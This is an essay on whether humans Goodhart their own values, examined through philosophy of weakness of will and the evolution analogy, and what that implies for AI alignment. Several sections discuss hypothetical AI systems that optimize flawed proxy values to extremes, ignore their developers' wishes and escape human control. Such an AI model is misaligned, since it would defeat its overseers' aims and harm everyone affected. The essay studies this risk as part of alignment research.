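# Whether Humans Goodhart Their Own Values, and What That Implies for AI

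## The argument from human behaviour

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who said in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The idea has become central to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Nobody can write down human values exactly, so an AI system will probably end up with an approximation of them. The worry is that a very capable system, pursuing the approximation hard enough, will ruin what people cared about.

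Humans are a useful test case because they are the best-studied example of general intelligence and, as with AI, nobody specified their values exactly. Evolution, upbringing and habit leave each person with a mix of drives and commitments, many of them rough proxies for what that person would call a good life. If people routinely wreck what they care about by pursuing these proxies, that is some evidence that AI systems with imperfect values would do the same. If people mostly don't, either the worry about AI needs revising or humans lack something that advanced AI would have. Alignment writers disagree about which of these is true, partly because they have different parts of Goodhart's law in mind.

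### Four ways for a measure to fail

Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics. Test marks are a fair sign of understanding as long as little depends on them. Once the head teacher pays bonuses for high marks, teachers drill their classes on past papers, so marks rise without any improvement in understanding. The marks are a proxy, a simpler quantity that people pursue in place of what they care about. Proxy failure is the point at which pursuing the proxy further makes things worse by the values it stood for.

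Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. An exam mark reflects both understanding and luck, so selecting the pupils with the highest marks also selects for luck. (If luck and understanding contribute equally to the spread of marks around an average of 60, pupils who score 90 have, on average, an understanding worth 75.) Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy far outside the range in which its link to the goal was observed. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, so the usual relation between its reading and storm damage no longer holds.

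Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with different aims. The standard illustration, possibly a legend, is the British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild on its own. Pupils with top marks still understand more than the average pupil, though less than a school that selects them hoped. For optimization to be ruinous, one of the other three mechanisms has to be at work.

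Optimists about human values accept that the regressional variant occurs. People misjudge flats and jobs, and the ones they choose tend to be a little worse than they looked. But optimists doubt that this grows into the extremal variant, which is the one pessimists about AI mostly fear. The dispute gets muddled because so many of the human examples are causal or adversarial. Companies tune slot machines, for instance, so gamblers who lose their savings on them are evidence that people can be exploited. That is a weaker claim than that people left alone will drive their own values to a ruinous extreme.

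### Value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading pessimist about AI, gave the extremal worry its best-known form in the claim that value is fragile. Remove only boredom from human values, he suggested, and the best possible future might be a single excellent experience replayed forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, looks for a general argument behind such examples and finds that the closest thing to one is extremal Goodhart. Spelled out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

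1. Training gives an AI system values that resemble human values without matching them.
2. In familiar situations, the resembling values and the right ones favour much the same actions.
3. A capable enough agent searches far beyond familiar situations and brings about whatever its own values rate highest. (This is the premise that human behaviour is supposed to test.)
4. That far out, the resemblance gives way. The option that the agent rates highest is, by human values, about as good as an option drawn at random.
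5. By human values, a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing, so the outcome is worth almost nothing.

In an article on what he calls *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky gives a reason why wider search should make matters worse. Suppose an agent has to choose among ten actions. Five have a true value of $10 each, and the agent's estimates of these are typically off by $2. The other five each lose $20, and the estimates of these are typically off by $100. None of the estimates is too high or too low on average. The agent will still choose a losing action about nine times in ten, because it picks the action with the highest estimate, and that is usually one of the five with large errors. Adding options strengthens the effect, which is why Yudkowsky expects a more powerful AI to find smaller flaws in its values and magnify them.

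It is unclear how much this proves. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has yet convincingly specified the exact conditions under which the curse applies. He also mentions an exception, in which two quantities follow a joint bell curve and rise together, so choosing the highest value of the visible one is still the best way to get a lot of the hidden one. Carlsmith likewise says the argument isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation in step 4 breaks down.

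Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the boredom example. She argues that deleting a whole component of human values is a large change, and hardly the sort of error that training on examples produces. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. That seems right about generators, but they draw typical faces, while step 3 is about an agent searching for the highest-scoring option. The image that a face detector rates most face-like may not look much like a face. So Grace's objection is strong against step 1, because it suggests that the initial error could be small, but it leaves step 3 mostly unaffected.

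Nothing in the five steps is specific to machines, so step 3 also applies to people. Carlsmith points out that people differ from one another in their values, at least slightly, and that the argument as usually stated sets no limit on how small a difference is enough. Taken at full strength, it makes each person a "paperclipper" to every other, after the stock example of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. The same holds between people and their own future selves, since a person's values may shift a little after reading a book. Carlsmith treats this as a reason to examine the premises more closely. If extremal Goodhart turns out not to apply between humans, he writes, that might be a clue about how far it applies to various kinds of AI.

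### Shard theory and the human evidence

The most developed case for taking humans as evidence comes from shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as influences on decisions that past reinforcement formed and particular contexts activate. In its example, a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a "shard", a standing tendency to favour friendly plans when friends are around or come to mind.

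A value of this kind is contextual, meaning that it shapes a person's choices in some situations but is not a score they try to maximize everywhere. A friendship shard might lead someone to phone a friend on a Sunday. An agent that maximized friendship would have to find the possible arrangement of the world that contains the most of it, and that arrangement might be grotesque.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope added that people's values enter their planning twice, once when they come up with plans and again when they compare them. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building thinks first of firefighters bringing her out. It doesn't occur to most people that an explosion would also get her out, so they never have to reject the idea. This matters for step 3 because Yudkowsky's ten-action example assumes an agent that scores every option, including the absurd ones. If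 people mostly come up with sensible options, a flawed sense of which plan is better has fewer chances to go badly wrong.

Grace makes a similar point without relying on shard theory. Exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system has, so every real agent, humans included, is what she calls a pseudo-agent, which can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She isn't wholly reassured by this, and remarks that people are already enough like maximizers to be alarming.

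Turner and Pope think alignment research has neglected the evidence from human minds. Billions of actual minds care about friends, relatives and sometimes animals, but they say researchers have dismissed these minds as messy products of evolution and studied idealized agents that nobody has built. They argue that if a mind cares about something, some process must produce that caring, and that process must have an explanation worth finding.

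Pope gave two reasons for looking for it. The modest one is that anyone who wants to align AI with human values needs to know what those values are and how they arise. The ambitious one is that the safest way to give an AI human-like values may be to copy the process that forms them in people, because a copied process can carry over features that nobody knew to ask for. He compared a hand-painted copy of a picture with a photograph. The photograph is more accurate in everything the camera records, but only the hand-painted copy might preserve the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. Unlike the modest reason, the ambitious one depends on a close likeness between learning in the brain and the training of neural networks, which Pope asserts and others dispute.

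Optimists start by observing that moderation is common. Most people like sugar, money and praise, and most of them eat dessert, go to work, enjoy a compliment and then turn to something else. Parents with no exact theory of what is good for a child raise children who are later glad of their upbringing. Turner's favourite example is his care for his brother. It is surely an imperfect copy of what his brother wants, but he does not expect a smarter version of himself to turn it into a disaster for his brother. Grace adds that people would probably still differ in their values after any amount of reflection, so "human values" refers to a range, and an AI whose values fell within it would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the long-run future to other humans. On this reading, step 3 fails for human minds, the ones researchers know best, because acting on imperfect values does not mean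 seeking their most extreme expression.

Pessimists think the same lives show people sliding towards proxies whenever their attention lapses. *The Natural State is Goodhart*, an essay on bureaucracy and lost purposes, treats this as the default in all problem-solving and argues that keeping hold of the real aim takes constant effort. On this view, drinkers, compulsive gamblers and ideologues who starve the people they set out to feed are the clearest cases of a general tendency. Pessimists attribute the moderation people do show to their limited power, since a person has one body, a few decades, and neighbours who push back. Carlsmith is less pessimistic and thinks many people would do far better than paperclips, but he grants part of this. He observes that people can live together partly because checks and balances spare them from finding out what the others would do with unlimited power.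 He also points to classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care chiefly about preventing suffering. Their views are similar, but with full control of the future the first would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty.

### Three questions about one traveller

Both readings draw on real facts, but their proponents talk past each other because they conflate three questions. *The Natural State is Goodhart* gives an example that separates these questions. Travellers say they want legroom, good service and few delays, but when they book, they see flights listed by price and choose by price.

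People obviously pursue proxies. A traveller who books the cheapest flight listed, for example, has probably let price stand in for a fuller set of preferences. Whether people pursue proxies to destructive extremes is a separate question. This traveller loses some sleep and legroom, but few people accept three connections and a night on an airport floor to save another ten dollars. Pessimists sometimes treat the plentiful evidence that people pursue proxies as proof that they do so to destructive extremes, while optimists tend to dismiss disasters that stop short of total ruin.

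The last and hardest of the three questions is whether the harm counts by the person's own values. If the traveller would gladly have paid forty dollars more for a decent seat had she stopped to think, then she failed by her own values. If she would rather have the forty dollars, then price was close to what she cared about all along, and an observer who prefers legroom would be wrong to call her choice a failure, because the two of them just have different tastes.

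With AI, the standard of comparison is fairly clear, because the fear is about the gap between the system's values and people's. With humans, there are several possible standards, and they support different conclusions. If the standard is evolution's objective, reproductive success, then a couple who use contraception have failed, which illustrates how a shaping process can miss its target. If the standard is the wishes of someone else, such as Turner's brother, the test is whether imperfect care for another person holds up as the carer grows more capable. A case shows an agent spoiling what it cares about itself only if the standard is the person's own values. Two people may drink the same amount every evening, one wishing each morning to have stopped and the other content with the bargain, so an observer can't tell from the amount alone whether someone is acting against their own values.

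## When a person fails by their own values

The two drinkers differ in how they regard their drinking, and a usable standard has to specify which of those differences count. Philosophers have suggested at least five signs that a person has failed by her own values. She might act against her own judgement at the time, break a resolution, regret the choice afterwards, disown the desire that moved her, or have tried beforehand to stop herself. Each sign identifies some real failures, but each also goes wrong in ways that matter for the argument about proxies.

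In an invented case, an engineer named Nadia wants to become head of her department. For three years she works most evenings and weekends, turns down dinners, forgets birthdays and misses a close friend's wedding. She gets the job, but by then her friends have stopped calling. A record of how she spent her time would fit two explanations. She might have taken rank as a sign of a good life and pursued it until her life got worse, which would be proxy failure. Or she might have wanted the job more than the friendships and thought losing them was a fair trade.

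### Acting against one's judgement

Akrasia means acting against what one judges, at that moment, to be the better course. Under Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), a person is akratic when she does something on purpose, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered. Suppose that on the night of a friend's birthday dinner, Nadia thinks it would be better on the whole to go, knows she could go, and carries on working. She is akratic because she has fallen short of a standard she herself applied that evening, and this makes akrasia look like the clearest criterion of the five.

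Some philosophers have denied that this ever happens, including Socrates in Plato's *Protagoras* and the twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare thought that judgements about what one ought to do exist to guide conduct, so they have to answer the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me go to the dinner", answers that question, and anyone who sincerely agrees to the command carries it out if they can. On this view, if Nadia was able to leave and stayed, she did not really think she ought to leave. If Hare is right, nobody fails by their own judgement at the moment of choice, and anyone can learn Nadia's values from her diary.

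Hare explained the apparent exceptions in two ways. Some people are psychologically unable to do what they think best, and others say "I ought to" when they mean only that most people would say so. J. L. Austin's story about a college dinner counts against the first explanation. An ice-cream pudding is cut into one segment per diner, and Austin, tempted, takes two, calmly and without losing control of himself. The second is harder to dismiss. When Nadia sighs that she really should see more of her friends, she may be repeating a conventional sentiment. An observer who took the remark as her considered judgement would then wrongly conclude that she was failing by her own values.

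Davidson thought nobody could prove that akratic acts exist, but he was certain that they do. On his account, the akratic person has weighed the considerations and seen which option they favour, but has not concluded that it is the better one, like a detective who sees that the evidence favours one suspect but holds back from naming him. Michael Bratman's counterexample is Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine. Sam says outright that it would be best to abstain, but keeps drinking. His case seems possible too. Alfred Mele's explanation is that a reward close at hand can motivate a person more strongly than they think it deserves.

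Even a real case of akrasia may not be a failure by the person's own values. In an example from Jonathan Bennett that Alison McIntyre took up, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and can't bring himself to do it. His judgement rests on the property rights of Jim's owner and leaves out his own affection for Jim. Nomy Arpaly's example is Emily, who has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry. She discounts her growing restlessness and sadness, though her talents don't suit the field. One day she quits on impulse, against her judgement, and she is right to. Arpaly holds that a person's best judgement is just another belief, and that Emily's quitting fits far more of what she believes and wants than staying would. (She does not advise people to act against their judgement, as the blog post *acting rationally* (2019) points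 out. Anyone who took that advice would simply have changed their mind about what was best.)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is defective however well things turn out. They are probably right. But a proxy failure is a bad result by the person's own values, and someone can reason badly and still get a good result.

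The opposite error is probably more common, because a person can lose what she cares about without once acting against her own judgment. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, describes a smoker who wants to give up soon but, just before each cigarette, prefers to smoke that one. No single cigarette prevents her from giving up soon. Her desires alone would lead her to refuse a cigarette only if she believed that refusing it would lead to giving up and that smoking it would rule that out. Similarly, Nadia compares one dinner with one deadline, judges correctly that missing one dinner won't end a friendship, and stays at her desk. After three years of evenings that each looked reasonable, she has an outcome she might never have accepted if she had considered it as a whole.

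### Breaking a resolution

Richard Holton thinks philosophers have been wrong to equate akrasia with weakness of will. He imagines a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat and cheerfully admits that he has never intended to. The man is akratic, but unlike someone who repeatedly vows to give up meat and gives in each time, he isn't weak-willed. For Holton, a resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat the contrary desires she expects to feel later, and weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires.

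This helps with the problem of the single evening. Suppose Nadia resolves in January to keep Fridays for her friends, because she knows she will face pressing deadlines. The choice of Friday is arbitrary, but once she has made the rule, working this Friday breaks it. In March a deadline comes and she drops the rule. By then she may sincerely think work matters more, since temptation can shift a person's judgement as well as her behaviour. In that case she isn't akratic, but she is still weak-willed. If she had dropped the rule because her friends had moved abroad, she would only have changed her plans.

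Holton needs the word "unreasonably" because some resolutions are silly. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and drinks after one, has shown good sense. But to decide which resolutions were reasonable, an observer needs some view of what the person cares about. Whether an action counts as a lapse also depends on which resolutions the person happens to make. Nadia would have had no lapse if she had resolved nothing, and if she had resolved to become head of department no matter what, the lapse would have been spending a Friday with friends.

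A person may also break a resolution and decide on the spot that it never mattered. The traditional view holds that akrasia, acting against one's own judgement, is the gravest form of irrationality. McIntyre points out that, on this view, rationalizing makes the person less irrational, because she no longer acts against her judgement. McIntyre thinks it is usually better to give in while admitting that one is doing so against one's judgement. Holton tries to solve this problem by excusing a change of mind only if the tempting desires did not produce it. He also thinks a resolution works through an intention to act and a second intention about the first, which together keep temptation from changing one's judgement. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first.

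Everyday judgments are not much help here. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran survey experiments and found that the ordinary notion of weakness of will is a loose cluster, not simply resolution-breaking, as Holton had once claimed. Neither akrasia nor a broken resolution was enough on its own for people to apply the term, and the moral quality of the act also affected their answers. So if Nadia's colleagues call her weak-willed, or refuse to, they may partly be expressing their opinion of ambition.

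### Regret

Regret is the easiest criterion to survey, and researchers have asked smokers about it many times. It also helps identify losses that build up slowly. Nadia can look back on the three years as a whole, which she never did while deciding about one evening at a time.

People can regret a choice without having failed by their own values. Suppose Nadia's company closes a month after her promotion. She will wish she had gone to the wedding, but she had good grounds for expecting the job to last, so her choice may have been reasonable when she made it. Or suppose she has a child at forty and comes to care more about people and less about rank. She now judges the choice by values she did not hold when she made it. If those later values could show that she had failed, then so could the values of a Nadia who grew colder with age and regretted only the Fridays she had spent with friends.

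Regret is weak evidence that a person has failed by their own values, because some regret comes with any hard choice. Holton notes that regret for an option one didn't choose feels different from regret at abandoning a resolution, which tends to bring shame or guilt. Nadia might miss her friends badly and still think she chose rightly. Lack of regret is also weak evidence that a person hasn't failed, because people adapt to what they have. Someone who has gone without close friends for years may forget what having them was like.

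A better criterion, and the one worth using, counts only the regret that Nadia would still feel if she set aside everything she learned afterwards and judged by what she cared about at the time. However, it requires some independent idea of what she cared about then, which regret was supposed to reveal.

### Wanting the desires one has

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes desires to do things from desires about those desires. A man may want to concentrate on his work and also want that desire to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this second desire a second-order volition, and he illustrated it with three drug addicts who are all physically unable to resist the drug.

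The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, always without success. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires and may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew his craving if it began to fade.

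All three take the drug, but only the first fails by his own values. Nadia could be like any of them. She might be ashamed of how much rank matters to her, she might never have thought about it, or she might be proud of her ambition and read executives' memoirs to keep it strong.

Reflective endorsement, meaning approval after informed and unhurried thought, is a stricter criterion than Frankfurt's. He allowed that a person might form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. By the stricter criterion, Nadia's pride in her ambition at the end of a good week is little evidence that she endorses it.

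It does not remove the main objection, which is that the approval may itself be a product of the failure. Gary Watson raises this objection in his introduction to the anthology *Free Will* (1982), where he asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have exactly the desires they want to have. He adds that higher-order desires are simply more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with those in turn. Frankfurt holds that a decisive commitment ends this threatened regress because it leaves no further question to ask, but thorough indoctrination would produce decisive commitments too. Watson himself separates what people value, which is a matter of practical judgement, from what they merely want, and he concedes that indoctrination is a problem for his account too.

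After three years in a firm that ranks everybody, Nadia might approve of her ambition however long she thought about it, because she has come to think of a good life in terms of rank. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of displacement value capture. Another test is whether she would have approved three years ago if she had seen where she was heading. This test identifies some failures but misjudges other cases, because people also grow into values that their younger selves would not have understood. A bored child made to practise the piano may become an adult who loves music, and few would call that a failure. It is hard to say how the pianist differs from Nadia without an opinion about whether music and rank are worth loving.

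### Binding oneself in advance

What people give up to restrict their own choices may be better evidence of their values than what they say. A person who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet has shown which of her desires she sides with before the temptation arrives. George Ainslie's work on discounting explains why people need to do this. He argues that people discount rewards hyperbolically, so a reward's value to them rises steeply as it gets close. In a simple version, a reward's present worth is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Suppose Nadia must choose between finishing a report one night, which is worth 60 to her, and a weekend with friends that starts three days later, which is worth 100. A week before that night, the report is worth 60/8, or 7.5, and the weekend 100/11, or about 9, so she plans to leave the report and see her friends. On the night itself, the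 report is worth 60 and the weekend 25, so she now prefers to finish the report. If she has already handed in her laptop, she keeps to her plan.

Self-binding is good evidence that a person is in conflict, but it doesn't show which side of the conflict is more truly their own. The willing addict who acts to renew his craving is binding himself to the drug. Nadia might leave her friends' group chat so that invitations won't tempt her away from work. Frankfurt also describes a doctor who restricts himself even though nothing has gone wrong. The doctor treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but he makes sure he can't act on it.

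Failing to bind oneself proves even less, because some people don't foresee the loss and others have no way to prevent it. The people who resist temptation best may be those whose habits keep it from arising, so an orderly life with no visible precautions can be the result of much earlier effort. The criterion is most convincing when someone sets up a barrier against a choice and later goes to some trouble to get around it.

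### Goals and errors in behaviour

All five criteria assume that an observer can distinguish what a person is aiming at from how well she aims. There is a mathematical reason to doubt this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how to infer someone's goals from her behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what she cares about, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. Her behaviour is then p(R). The observer knows what she would do in every possible situation and has to recover p and R from that.

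We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person has failed by their own values, because every reward function fits. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces exactly the same behaviour. Nadia may care about friendship and fail to notice slow losses. She may want exactly what she chose each evening and be perfectly rational. She may want nothing and act from habit. She may even want the reverse of what she got and choose the worst option by her own values every time.

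Scientists usually discard absurd hypotheses like the last one by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and in any reasonable programming language the absurd accounts are about as short as an account can be. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward gives another account of about the same length with the opposite goals. The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it acts, though this is a plausible argument rather than a proof.

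The result applies to the criteria as well as to Nadia's diary. When Nadia tells a friend that she regrets the promotion, that is one more thing she does, and it counts as evidence only if we assume that her calm remarks to friends are a better guide to her goals than her evenings at the office. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which merely reordering the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

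Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that judging people's goals is hopeless. People constantly judge one another to be irrational, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest finding a minimal set. The five criteria are reasonable candidates for such a set, and their flaws are a reason not to rely on any one of them alone.

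Another reply is to look inside the person's head for their goal. An appendix gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker with a full house. Only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob is betting as if he holds it. Alice calls. She may want the money and be estimating her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be inferring from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reasoning differs in the two cases, so someone who could read it could tell which goal she had. This is mostly a hope for human brains, since a researcher would still have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

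### Whether there are true values to betray

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, goes further and rejects the usual assumption in Goodhart's law that a person has true values behind the proxy. Anyone trying to infer a person's values has to decide what counts as the person, what to do when she says different things on different days, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never faced. Different decisions give very different answers, and no fact about the person settles which are correct. Even simple statements of preference rely on different models of her. "I like dancing" is about how she spends her evenings, while "I like sugar" is about a few seconds of taste.

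He accepts that people value things in the ordinary sense, and he wants to keep what is useful in Goodhart's law. His version of the law compares one reasonable model of a person's values with others. For example, a person who likes both sugar and dancing but stays at home eating sugar has gone wrong, because the plan looks good only on a model of her values that leaves out nearly everything else she cares about.

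One objection is that Steiner's examples show how hard it is to infer a person's values, but a good description of those values could still exist. Another is that some arguments from Goodhart's law assume exact values only as a concession, as an impossibility result might, to make the conclusion stronger. They show that even if a person has exact values, optimizing an approximation of them can still end badly. If the person's values are less definite, the optimizer still has only an approximation, so the problem remains.

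That seems a good defence of Goodhart's law as a warning about AI. It is much less useful for deciding whether Nadia has failed, because judging her requires an actual standard, not a supposed one. Steiner's version is more practical here, and it suggests how to use the criteria. The criteria go wrong for different reasons, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than any single result.

Suppose Nadia set her Fridays aside and then gave them up, thought on the day of the wedding that she ought to be there, and now wishes she had gone and dislikes the ambition that kept her away. Only a very contrived account of her goals could deny that she failed by her own values. If she instead never resolved anything, thought each evening well spent, and would do the same again knowing the consequences, then she got what she wanted. The case is harder if she felt no conflict and is sincerely content,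 but her younger self would have been appalled. The criteria conflict here, and it is more accurate to record that than to force a verdict.

| Criterion | Evidence of failure by the person's own values | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | She judged at the time that another open course was better overall | Her judgement may be faulty, as Huck's and Emily's were; slow losses may involve no conflict on any one day |
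| Broken resolution | She dropped a reasonable resolution because of the temptation she made it to resist | The result depends on what she happened to resolve |
| Regret | She wishes she had chosen otherwise, judging by what she knew and cared about then | Hindsight, changed values, or ordinary sadness at a cost |
| Reflective endorsement | After informed and unhurried thought, she rejects the desire that won | The pursuit may have shaped the values she now judges by |
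| Self-binding | She set up a barrier against the choice, then got round it | People also bind themselves to proxies, and rarely guard against losses they don't foresee |

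## Contraception and sweeteners

A couple who use contraception are satisfying a desire that evolved because sex led to children, but they are failing by evolution's objective, which alignment writers usually call inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of a person's genes that reach later generations, through their own children or relatives they have helped. As Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter*, people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and sexual pleasure doesn't depend on whether a child could result.

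In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations put global fertility at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, the rate at which a population roughly replaces itself. South Korea's statistics office reported 0.75 for 2024. Contraception explains only part of the decline, since people also marry later and pay more to raise each child, but it lets them have fewer children without giving up sex.

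Sweeteners are a similar case. Our ancestors benefited from eating energy-rich food, and they evolved a taste for sweetness because it was a good sign of energy at the time. Sucralose tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes how Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this example in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

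The third example is that few men try to donate sperm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, Scott Alexander imagines a man whose driving goal is to have as many children as possible. The man would donate a great deal of sperm to sperm banks, which Alexander calls the winning move in the evolutionary game. *Ethical sperm donation* quotes an article's claim that the average donor at Cryos, a Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25 children, and mentions an American donor who had apparently passed 200. Sperm banks reject many applicants, but hardly any man sees applying as a major opportunity.

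### What Yudkowsky and Soares infer

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if anyone builds it. The evolution analogy supports one step of the argument. Selection kept minds whose drives led to survival and reproduction in the conditions of the time, but those minds did not aim at reproduction as such. When people invented new options, the same drives no longer reliably led to survival and reproduction. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a liking for sugary and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but then technology gave them Oreos and Doritos. He expects a small mismatch in an AI system's goals to grow in the same way once the system is capable enough to invent its own equivalent of junk food.

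In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares argues that humans do not literally optimize for genetic fitness. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that serves the same survival function more efficiently, and to adjust their attractiveness so that they lose no mates. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would not. Most parents would also go on loving their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes, which suggests that parents care about the children themselves.

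The second claim is that if an AI cared about goodness the way people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. Soares concedes that this is more controversial, and he argues for it from extremal Goodhart. The human examples directly support the first claim, but they support the second only if a capable AI would optimize much harder than people do, and people's behaviour is poor evidence of that.

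### Whose standard the couple fail

Very few users of contraception fail by their own values. Two people who want two children, have two and then use contraception have got what they wanted. They don't regret it, and after thinking it over they would do it again. If someone offered them a pill that would make them want as many descendants as possible, they would probably refuse it, just as Soares refuses to give up his enjoyment of scenery. The same goes for someone who drinks diet cola to have the sweetness without the sugar. (A drinker who expects to lose weight this way may be disappointed. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners for weight control, because it found no long-term benefit. That is a mistake about the means, though, and the drinker's goal is still her own.)

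In a 2025 United Nations Population Fund survey of 14 countries, nearly one in five adults of reproductive age did not expect to have the number of children they wanted. The obstacle they mentioned most often was money. These people have missed something they value, but few of them missed it because they pursued sex as a proxy for children.

Contraception is therefore poor evidence that people Goodhart their own values, but it is evidence about training. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to the developers and humans to the AI, so humans are the system that ended up with goals other than the ones it was selected for. This is worrying for developers, because a similar outcome with AI would be bad for them, but it isn't evidence about whether the new goals are bad for the system that has them. An AI could fully achieve what it values and still be a disaster for everyone else.

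Soares agrees that natural selection isn't an agent and can't want anything, but he isn't reassured by the argument that humans therefore haven't let anyone down. Humans don't care what selection was "for", and wouldn't care even if it could tell them. He expects an AI to be just as indifferent to its developers' wishes, which are also not fully coherent.

### How far evolution resembles training

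Critics of the analogy dispute what people's use of condoms implies for a machine that engineers train deliberately. Carlsmith argues that selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness because nobody had the concept until recently. AI developers are better placed because their systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing early in training, and so already have concepts like helpfulness and honesty when developers start to shape their motives. Carlsmith admits that a system can understand a concept without being moved by it, but he thinks early understanding makes the concept more likely to become one of its motives.

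Our ancestors' lack of a concept of genetic fitness is at most part of the reason that selection did not make people pursue it. They did know what grandchildren were, and wanting many of them would have been an excellent substitute. Yet selection did not produce people who plan their lives around having grandchildren either. People often put comfort, curiosity or status first.

Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, disputes the premise that selection had a single target. In his peppered moth example, 1% of a light moth's 300 offspring survive to breed, which gives it a fitness of 3. On sooty trees a dark moth is harder for birds to see, so 1.33% of its offspring survive and its fitness is 4. Dark moths then go from half the population to almost nine-tenths in seven generations. When the air gets cleaner, the advantage reverses.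 Sotala concludes that selection favours particular traits, such as darkness, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. On that view, it makes more sense to ask whether humans still want the things that selection favoured than to say they were supposed to want fitness.

Sotala thinks they mostly do. Selection favoured caring about one's children along with many other motives, and a 2022 study found that only 22% of people neither had nor wanted children. Limiting family size is not new either. He cites anthropological work on foragers, who have fewer children than farmers and sometimes resort to infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He concludes that people balance children against other goods much as they always have. If he is right, an AI trained to care about people might keep caring about them as its abilities grow.

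Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, replied that the moths' colour did not change at random. Dark moths spread because darkness helped them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer to the real target than any colour. He also thinks the old drives can persist while their results change drastically, and that this is all the analogy requires. Sotala replied that he accepts a weak version of the argument, in which a drive instilled by training may have different effects in a new environment, by some unknown amount. He rejects the strong version, in which the effects will by default be so different that the original goal is unrecognizable.

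Contraception shows that human drives can separate from evolution's target, reproductive success, but not how far drives and target would separate in another case. Even in humans, it is unclear how far they have separated. Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human intelligence enormously increased our species' reproductive success, making it a triumph by evolution's measure. There are now over eight billion people. But most of that growth came before fertility dropped below replacement in half the world's countries, and today's population doesn't show what people will do with more powerful technology.

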